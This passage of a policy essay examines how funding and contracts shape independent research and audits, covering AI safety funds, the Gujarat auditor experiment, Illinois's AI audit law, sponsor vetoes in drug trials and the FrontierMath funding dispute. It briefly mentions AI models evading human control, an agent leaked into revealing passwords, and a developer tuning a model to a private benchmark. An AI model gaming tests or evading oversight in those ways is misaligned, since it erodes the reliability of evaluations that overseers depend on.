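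A levy on AI companies would require legislation, but it could easily raise more than the voluntary pools. At 0.1%, the lowest rate in the gambling levy, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $10 million a year, roughly what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. The difficulty would be finding a public body that could spend the money without political interference.

| Fund | Who pays | Who sets topics | Who picks grantees | Do payers approve the choices? | Can payers stop? |
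|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | HEI, with advice from sponsors | Research committee | No | Yes, at five-year renewals |
| Council for Tobacco Research, ordinary grants | Cigarette makers | Council staff and scientific board | Scientific director, advised by the board | No, by McAllister's account | Yes |
| Council for Tobacco Research, special projects | Cigarette makers | Companies and their lawyers | Company lawyers, after the scientific director's appraisal | Yes | Yes, project by project |
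| UK gambling levy | Licensed gambling companies | Public research body, under government direction | Public research body | No stated role | Only by giving up the licence |
| Italian drug charge | Drug companies | AIFA | AIFA | No stated role | Only by ending promotion |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropists | Frontier Model Forum, previously Meridian | Unnamed reviewers | Not stated | Yes |
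| The Alignment Project | Government, AI companies and philanthropists | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, after expert review | No, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Wealthy donors | Donors and advisers | Advisers recommend | Yes | Yes |

### Evidence that pooling changes findings

The most direct evidence comes from another tobacco-funded pool, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies created in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed some of its projects, while tobacco executives chose others themselves. Between 1989 and 1993, the center spent $11.2 million on the reviewed projects and $4.0 million on those the executives chose. In *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the two groups. The projects executives chose were more likely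 to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to use them to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places.

The same companies paid for both groups of projects, so a difference in funders can't explain the result. But the groups studied different things. Almost two thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke, whereas 70% of the reviewed projects examined other indoor pollutants and could hardly have supported or contradicted the industry on smoking. The comparison therefore shows that control over selection matters, but not how much of the effect came from the choice of topic and how much from the choice of scientist. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence about the effect on findings, but it changed both who assigned the auditors and who paid them.

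The case for HEI rests mostly on its reputation. Greenbaum points to nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews, and to how often researchers and policymakers cite them. But he ran HEI, and citations don't show whether the same scientists would have reached different conclusions with money from the EPA or a car company alone. Reputation is still relevant because the founders wanted research that both sides would accept. The gambling levy is too new to provide much evidence, and its first formal review may not come until 2030.

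A fund's good reputation can also mislead. The Council for Tobacco Research had a board of respected scientists for decades. Its special projects would have been easier to spot if it had published a list of every project it funded and who approved each one. The AI Safety Fund could publish such a list now, along with each company's contribution and any role the companies had in choosing grantees.

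## Assigning and paying auditors centrally

A pooled fund can separate companies from the researchers they pay for. An audit is harder to separate from its funder because it examines one particular company, which usually also chooses and pays the auditor. Under central assignment, a separate body chooses the auditor and pays it from a common fund. Economists tested this on factories in India, and in September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a version for AI.

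### How auditors learn to be lenient

Suppose a proper audit costs $10,000 and an honest auditor charges $11,000. A rival charges $6,000, takes no measurements and writes that the client meets the standard. Every client saves $5,000 by choosing the rival, and a client that would fail a proper audit also gets a passing report. After a few years the honest auditor has lost most of its clients or started copying the rival, even though nobody has offered a bribe.

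In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Auditors have an interest in rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but very similar undercutting had already happened in the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards seemed strong. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

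Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 ($800). Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

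### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

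Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The auditors knew their readings might be checked.

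In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000, so rewarding accuracy did not raise total fees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings in both groups with independent readings from the same chimney or drain.

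The results from the old system were largely fictional. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, a range that let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range. They found 59% over the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%.

Across all the pollutants, the colleges found that 56% of readings under the old system met the legal standard, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system this gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, with auditors in the new system reporting 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with the colleges' 14%.

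Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself and check whether the improvement came only from better auditors choosing to join the new system. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the new system, so these firms evidently knew how to report high pollution and had been choosing not to under the old one.

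About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre on one common measure of organic waste in water, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

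The share of readings that met the legal standard hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over. The estimated fall in pollution depends on a few extremely dirty plants that remained in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

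The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which of the reforms mattered

The experiment can't show how much central payment achieved by itself, because every plant in the new system got all the reforms. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no supervision could keep the extra money. Re-measurement would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would attract clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

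Some evidence about individual parts of the system mostly favours checking the auditors' work. Pollution reported by auditors in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the pay mattered. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had re-measured pollution at one of their client plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The experiment therefore supports central payment combined with checks on auditors much more strongly than central payment without checks.

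The central pool also contained money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether an industry that pays into a pool will try to control it. Two years may be too short to reveal other problems. The researchers suggest that the people doing the re-measuring might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Checking an AI auditor's work

A second team can check some of an AI auditor's work, just as it can check a pollution reading. It can run the same test on the same version of a model, or check whether a company carried out the pre-release evaluations promised in its safety policy. A regulator could arrange such checks on a random fifth of each audit, as in Gujarat.

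The most important judgements are harder to check by repeating them. If an auditor concludes that a company's tests are good enough to show that a model won't evade human control, there is no correct measurement to compare that conclusion with, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. Paying auditors for agreeing with each other would reward whoever gave the conventional answer and penalise an auditor who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed.

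A different check could at least measure how carefully auditors look. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an inspector's supervisor secretly changes something, then sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could remove a required approval from a company's records or alter a test log, and pay a bonus to auditors who found the change. A few people at the company would have to know, and they might tip off the auditor. Finding a missing approval also shows only that an auditor is thorough, not that they judge risk well.

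Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and many have ties to AI companies. If six were qualified and four had to recuse themselves from auditing a given company, only two would be left in the draw, and the company could prepare for both.

Auditors also need time to learn how an AI company trains and tests its models, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields such as finance, where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs. A three-year term that the company could not end early would probably suit AI. The auditor might grow friendly with the company's staff in that time, but pleasing them could not extend its term.

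### The proposed clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal body to organise AI audits. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly. AI companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. The system is also meant to support new auditing firms.

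Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They want Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing the auditors instead. This is sensible, but political pressure could reach the clearinghouse as well. An official who can't rewrite an audit might still influence who carries it out. Drawing auditors at random from a published list, as the Gujarat researchers did from the certified firms that volunteered, would give officials much less influence than choosing auditors case by case.

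Central assignment and payment are the parts of the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Accreditation looks like a much weaker safeguard, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they were inventing readings. Government oversight would be most useful if it included repeating some of the auditors' work. If a repeated test costs as much as the original, repeating a fifth of the tests would add about 20% to the testing bill, a small expense for companies of this size.

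The opt-in fee is the biggest departure from the experiment. Plants in Gujarat could not choose between the two systems, yet about 30% filed no audit report in a typical year, although eligible plants were legally required to file. Duflo and colleagues found signs that some especially dirty plants under the old system did not file. AI companies could stay out of a voluntary scheme much more easily. If four careful companies joined and two reckless ones stayed out, the clearinghouse could produce four accurate audits but no information about the two companies that most needed auditing.

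A company could also leave the clearinghouse after a harsh audit. The clearinghouse's managers would therefore face the same pressure when setting standards and listing auditors as the manager of a voluntary research fund. Requiring members to commit for five years would reduce this pressure, and a compulsory fee would reduce it further.

Companies may need some reward for joining a voluntary scheme. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a rival model in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in would gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Competition could well produce better testing methods, but if companies can choose their verifier, it could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*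 (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. That danger seems greatest where companies choose their verifier and a favourable report brings legal protection, because the protection makes a lenient verifier even more attractive.

### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois has made audits compulsory but lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, much as they already choose their outside evaluators. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers of very large models to hire a third party every year from January 2028 to audit their compliance. It applies to developers whose annual revenue, counting affiliates, is above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway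 and colleagues, 2026).

The Act has several rules to protect the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published, though the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

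The rule on payment, like Apollo Research's ban on fees that depend on results, does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. The Act also sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client or how much of its income can come from one developer. In those respects, an auditor in Illinois could be more dependent on its client than a financial auditor in Europe. Even Gujarat's old system, which failed badly, had a three-year limit and a certificate that auditors could lose.

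James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, point out in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026) that the Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They also argue that many specialist evaluators would be ineligible because they have research relationships with the developers. That seems too strong, since the Act bars financial interests and does not mention research relationships. However, it does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that receives free model access, as METR does, could take the work. It is also unclear whether an auditor's employee who owns shares in the developer must stay off the audit or only disclose the shares.

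| | Old system in Gujarat | Gujarat experiment | Proposed clearinghouse | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The clearinghouse | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool raised for the study | AI companies that opt in | The AI company |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, with little scrutiny in practice | Engineering colleges, by re-measuring 20% of readings | The federal government | No dedicated body |
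| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The standard that Illinois auditors apply also differs from a pollution limit because the developer largely writes it. The Act requires each developer to publish a safety framework covering certain topics, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities, and then to follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a precise framework.

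Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems early. This is good advice for a developer that wants to comply, but a trial audit would also let a developer learn how strict a prospective auditor is before hiring it for the audit that the public will see.

Accurate audits might have less effect in Illinois than in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than the fine, so it is important that readers trust the published report.

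A federal scheme could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state's emergency management agency has approved as equivalent. That law must require independent audits, so a voluntary clearinghouse would probably not qualify.

Illinois could also adopt central assignment on its own. Large developers already share the cost of administering the Act through fees that the emergency management agency collects. With an amendment, the agency could use the same fees to pay auditors and could choose them at random from those without conflicts of interest. By January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins, the agency must report on any changes it recommends to the Act. Even if developers kept choosing their own auditors, the agency could hire a second auditor each year to repeat part of one randomly chosen audit.

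## Publication rights and sponsor vetoes in research contracts

An auditor may have to sign an agreement with a company before seeing its records, even if a neutral body chose and paid the auditor. Researchers sign similar agreements with sponsors, usually before anyone knows the results, so a limit on publishing them can look like a formality. A publication right protects researchers from a sponsor veto, the power to block, alter or indefinitely delay publication. Several ordinary clauses can have the same effect as a veto, though few contracts use the word.

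### How ordinary clauses become a veto

Suppose an AI company pays a university team to test whether its coding agent reports its own mistakes. The contract gives the company 30 days to review the draft paper. This review is reasonable because the company may notice a factual error or a trade secret. But if every revised draft starts a new 30-day review, and the team needs two weeks to answer each set of comments, five rounds will take about seven months. The contract should therefore limit the company to one review.

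Any further delay needs a stated reason and a fixed end. The usual reason is a patent application, since in many countries an inventor who publishes first can lose the right to a patent. A security flaw is another good reason. If the team finds a way to make the agent leak customers' passwords, the company should have time to fix it. A delay "until the company completes its internal review" has no fixed end, so the company could use it to block publication indefinitely.

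The company's comments on a draft do no harm if the researchers decide what to do with them. If the contract obliges the researchers to adopt the comments, the company can rewrite the conclusion without ever refusing permission to publish. A clause requiring the company's approval explicitly lets it veto publication. Some contracts limit this veto by barring the company from withholding approval unreasonably, but the researchers may then have to prove in court that a refusal was unreasonable, which few small research groups can afford.

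A right to publish is of little use without the data. The company can reasonably own its product's logs, as long as the team can keep a copy, analyse it and publish what it finds. If the company can take the logs back or declare everything in them confidential, the team may be able to publish its opinions but not the evidence for them.

Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to end a study early, such as danger to participants or cost. But a sponsor that can see early results and stop for any reason can end an embarrassing study before there is a finding to publish.

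Confidentiality clauses properly cover customers' data, details of unreleased models and instructions that would help an attacker. If they also cover the researchers' own findings, they give the company a veto over publication. A clause can also keep the contract itself secret, so that the researchers can publish their results but can't disclose who paid for them.

### The Synthroid study

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. It wanted to show that Synthroid worked better than three competing versions. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claims that the other versions were not equivalent. *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA (Rennie, 1997), quotes the contract that Dong signed in 1988, which said the data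 were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories", as the company was then called.

By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four versions were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. While the study was under way, company staff had inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems. Two university investigations then found only minor, easily corrected faults. JAMA sent the paper to five reviewers, accepted it and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Twelve days before that date, Dong withdrew it because the university had told her it would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

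The University of California already had a good rule, which forbade vetoes and gave sponsors 30 days to comment, plus up to 60 more if they wanted to apply for a patent. But nobody checked Dong's contract against the rule before she signed. According to Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, the contract looked so much like others UCSF routinely approved that Dong did not have to send it to the contracts office. A university lawyer later assured her that the clause would not stop her from publishing. Another lawyer took the opposite view after Boots's impending sale of its drug business had increased the possible damages.

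In 1995 company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, without crediting her team, in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. They concluded that the four versions were not equivalent as treatments. The clause prevented Dong's team from publishing its own analysis in reply. Dong's senior co-author also stayed away from a private debate at the American Thyroid Association about whether to send the company a letter asking it to allow publication, partly because the contract forbade him from discussing the study. The association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the company, narrowly voted against sending the letter.

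Carter Eckert, the company's president, said he had stopped a flawed study that "would have put millions of patients at risk". If he believed that, he could have published his criticisms alongside the paper, as his company eventually did. Rennie was an editor at JAMA and was based at UCSF, so he was not a neutral observer, but the contract's wording and the results of the university's investigations don't depend on his opinion.

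The company stopped blocking the paper in November 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page story and the Food and Drug Administration found that the company had marketed Synthroid misleadingly. JAMA published the paper the following April. The researchers estimated that consumers would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generic versions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). If doctors had made that switch as soon as JAMA first planned to publish, the delay would have cost consumers nearly $800 million. Prescribing habits rarely change so fast, so the real cost was probably lower, but still far more than the cost of having a lawyer review the contract.

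### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, led two trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored both trials and could end either at any time. The 1993 contract for one, a randomised trial, let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended. The contract for the other, which followed patients already taking the drug, had no confidentiality clause.

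In early 1996 Olivieri found signs in the follow-up trial that the drug lost its effect over time, which could leave patients with damaged organs. Apotex disagreed. The hospital's research ethics board decided she had to inform patients, and when she prepared to do so, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. She presented her findings at a scientific meeting anyway. In 1997 she identified a second possible risk, liver damage, and told her patients and regulators despite further threats.

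In 2001, an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) found that Apotex had acted against the public interest and that neither the hospital nor the University of Toronto had given Olivieri effective support. CAUT had helped Olivieri before the inquiry began, and an earlier review commissioned by the hospital had blamed her. However, the later inquiry had many documents that the earlier reviewer lacked. By then, a colleague who had testified against Olivieri had admitted sending anonymous letters attacking her, after lying about it for months.

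The worrying results came from the trial without a confidentiality clause, so banning such clauses would not have protected Olivieri. She needed a contract that explicitly allowed her to disclose risks, and someone to pay her lawyers if Apotex sued. A doctors' mutual defence organisation provided legal help for the first two years, but its main job was to limit her legal exposure, not to defend her right to publish. The hospital did not promise to support her against a lawsuit until January 1999.

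The inquiry did not think Olivieri's right to speak depended on whether later studies confirmed her findings. Patients cannot give informed consent to stay in a trial if the investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk and keeps it from them. This is a convincing argument for letting researchers warn people before a dispute with the sponsor is settled. A mistaken warning can also do harm, for instance by frightening patients away from a useful drug, but the sponsor can answer it in public.

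Unlike the University of California, the University of Toronto had a policy that allowed the restriction, letting sponsors keep results confidential for a year after a project ended. The hospital's ethics board had approved both trials without reading the contracts. In 2001 the university and its affiliated hospitals announced they would ban clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. The inquiry recommended that ethics boards review contracts as well as research plans. It also proposed that contracts include the statement "I have the right and the responsibility to disclose relevant information" about a drug's safety or effectiveness.

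The university had its own reason to avoid a fight with Apotex, because the two had been discussing a major donation since 1991. In 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its hospitals. They suspended the talks when the dispute became public. The inquiry warned that such talks can make it hard for administrators to stay objective when a donor is in conflict with a researcher.

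### How common restrictions are

Dong and Olivieri became well known because they resisted. Researchers who quietly accept a veto leave little trace, so the best evidence comes from trial protocols, the detailed plans that researchers submit to ethics committees.

An early study by Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined industry-initiated trials approved in Denmark, 44 from 1994–95 and 44 from 2004. Publication was restricted in 40 of the older trials and 41 of the newer ones, so the publicity about Synthroid and Olivieri had made no visible difference there. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) reports that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

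Kasenda and colleagues studied 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company had a right to "disapprove or at least review" a paper. The researchers had planned to count the two powers separately but combined them because the wording was often ambiguous, so the 86% includes an unknown number of harmless review clauses.

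In a later Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to get the documents for 42 trials approved between October 2012 and March 2013. Companies were the main or only sponsors of 32 trials and gave money, staff or products to the other ten.

| Term | Trials, out of 42 |
|---|---|
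| Sponsor may review papers or presentations | 30 (71%) |
| Researchers may not publish for a set period | 22 (52%) |
| Sponsor may delay publication | 21 (50%) |
| Researchers must follow the sponsor's comments | 13 (31%) |
| Sponsor owns all the data | 20 (48%) |
| Sponsor may stop the trial for any reason | 23 (55%) |

Among the 32 fully sponsored trials, 29 (91%) restricted publication in some way. This figure is easy to misread because the restrictions included rights of review, and in 14 of all 42 trials researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments. A temporary ban on publishing can also make sense in a trial with many hospitals, where one hospital's results could mislead. A duty to follow the sponsor's comments, which 13 trials imposed, is much harder to defend. Only one of the ten partly sponsored trials had any explicit restriction, so at least 12 of those 13 were fully sponsored.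 The sponsor could therefore dictate changes in more than a third of the fully sponsored trials.

None of the consent forms for the 30 restricted trials told patients about the restrictions. Many patients join trials to help others, and they might have decided differently if they had known the sponsor could hold back the results. The sample is small and more than a decade old, and the documents were often unclear. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish the wording of the clauses.

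Readers of a published trial usually can't tell whether the sponsor had a veto. Kasenda and colleagues found 268 published trials whose protocols set out the publication terms, and 197 of the papers did not mention those terms. In 25 papers, the authors suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions. Journals could ask to see the contract instead of relying on the authors' description.

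Restrictions are also common outside drug trials. Rennie cites a 1994 study of American research centres run jointly by universities and companies. It found that 35% of their agreements let the sponsor delete information from papers and 53% let the sponsor delay publication.

In a survey of more than 2,000 American life scientists published in 1997, 20% said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28% (about one in 18 of everyone surveyed) had done so at least partly to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The question covered delays that scientists chose as well as those that sponsors imposed, so contracts can't explain all of them.

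A follow-up in 2006 separated scientists by funding. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) reports that 5% of those with industry funding described a delay of more than six months meant to hold back unwelcome results, compared with 1% of the others. Scientists with industry funding may work on different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, these figures suggest that sponsors suppress results much less often than their contracts would allow. The protocol studies measure sponsors' power to suppress results, which can still matter if researchers soften a paper to avoid a dispute.

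Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow only short publication delays, usually under six months, to protect confidential information and prepare patent applications. Kneller and colleagues analysed interviews with 90 companies and found that disputes over publication were frequent in narrowly focused projects but rare in exploratory ones. This suggests that disputes may be frequent in AI evaluations, which often focus on a single company's product.

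### The FrontierMath contract

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved slightly over 25% (Fortune, 2025). That day Epoch AI disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned set of 50. The contract let Epoch AI test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the scores, but Epoch AI could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement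 and received shortly before o3 appeared.

The restriction kept readers from knowing that the company with the most impressive score had paid for the test and had access to most of the answers. It did not give OpenAI a veto over results, so Epoch AI could have published a score of 5% for o3. The restriction also affected the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Some commenters objected that contributors might have refused to help a company improve its models if they had known.

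In reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He apologised and said Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable term. Epoch AI later said, however, that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. If Epoch AI could mention a company but not name it, the two accounts are compatible, and the contract explains only part of the secrecy.

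Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but one contributor pointed out that outsiders would still struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Even without training on a private test, a company can use it to compare early versions of a model and keep the changes that raise its score.

The 50 problems with secret solutions were meant to allow an independent check. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own the problems and see them in advance. The criticism is fair because a company that has the problems could hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions makes cheating harder and more expensive, but readers would have more reason to trust scores from a test that no developer has seen.

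Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Errors are harder to find in any test that must stay private, and the ban on sharing problems without OpenAI's permission limited Epoch AI's freedom to ask outsiders to look for them.

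A newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems has better terms. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers, and its *FrontierMath* commits it to offering access on equal terms, with no exclusive deals. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026, so Epoch AI still has a financial tie to OpenAI, but readers can now see the tie and rival companies can buy the same access.

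### A model clause

A contract for AI safety research could avoid most of these problems with wording like this:

> The researchers may publish their methods and all their results without the sponsor's consent. They will send the sponsor each paper once, 30 days before submitting it. The sponsor may comment, but the researchers decide what to change. They will remove personal data, trade secrets and security details that the sponsor gave them in confidence. The study's results are never confidential. The sponsor may delay a paper by up to 60 more days to apply for a patent or fix a security flaw, but must give its reason in writing. The researchers may report a risk of serious harm at any time to regulators and to the people in danger. They may keep and analyse all the data from the study. From the day the contract begins, they may disclose who paid for the study and what data the sponsor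 can see. These rights continue after the contract ends, whoever ends it and for whatever reason.

The time limits match those in the University of California's old rule. CAUT's 2012 principles are stricter, capping any delay at 60 days. A shorter limit may suit AI research, because a company can replace a model within 90 days and then dismiss a paper about the old model as out of date.

Under this clause, Dong could have published in 1991 without asking Boots for permission. The company could still have published a hostile analysis, but readers could have compared it with hers. Boots could also have threatened to sue on other grounds, so she would still have needed the university's support.

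With the clause, Olivieri could have warned her patients at once, and Apotex could not have regained control of the data by ending the trials, but it would not have had to keep paying for them. An AI company could likewise respond to an early warning by cutting off access to its model. The researchers could still publish, but they could not finish the study. A contract can reduce this risk by guaranteeing access for a minimum period, with exceptions only for reasons such as a security emergency.

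In the Danish trials, the clause would have removed the duty to follow sponsors' comments and any open-ended delays, but kept a right of review. For FrontierMath, it would have let Epoch AI name OpenAI from the start. OpenAI could still have owned the problems and seen the solutions, but mathematicians could have considered both facts before agreeing to contribute. Benchmark contracts should also state in writing whether the sponsor may use the problems to train or improve its models.

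Britain's Lambert Agreements, a set of model contracts for universities and companies, include an option for the sponsor to control publication if it pays the project's full economic cost. Kneller and colleagues suggest that other countries might copy this. This option seems reasonable for routine product development, where the company could have done the work itself and nobody else needs the results. It suits safety research badly, because the payment compensates the university but not the people who might be harmed by a danger they never heard about.

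A good clause is also useless if researchers sign a different one, as Dong did. A university can require its contracts office to approve every agreement, but a nonprofit with ten staff may have no such office and little money for lawyers. It may also fear that a company will take its work to a less demanding group. To address that problem, the Olivieri inquiry recommended that public research funders require every institution they support to ban clauses that stop researchers from disclosing risks, even in projects that other sponsors pay for. The large philanthropic funders of AI safety could set a similar condition, which would leave companies with fewer groups willing to accept a veto. These funders could also pay for a shared lawyer to review contracts.

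## Firewalls and independent boards

A publication right protects researchers from a sponsor outside their organisation but does little about pressure from inside, where the person who raises the money may sit next to the person who writes the findings. Newspapers handle this with a firewall, a rule or structure that keeps people who handle money out of decisions about content. Medical trials have their own versions. AI companies are the hardest case because they pay the salaries of the researchers who study their products.

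### How a newsroom firewall works

Suppose a carmaker spends $2 million a year on advertisements in a newspaper, and a reporter there learns that one of the carmaker's models has faulty brakes. With a firewall, the advertising staff do not attend news meetings or see drafts. The editor answers to the publisher, not to the head of advertising. The publisher sets the newsroom's budget once a year, so no reporter immediately loses a job if the carmaker cancels its advertisements. The reporter asks the carmaker to comment on the facts, but nobody at the company reads the article before publication.

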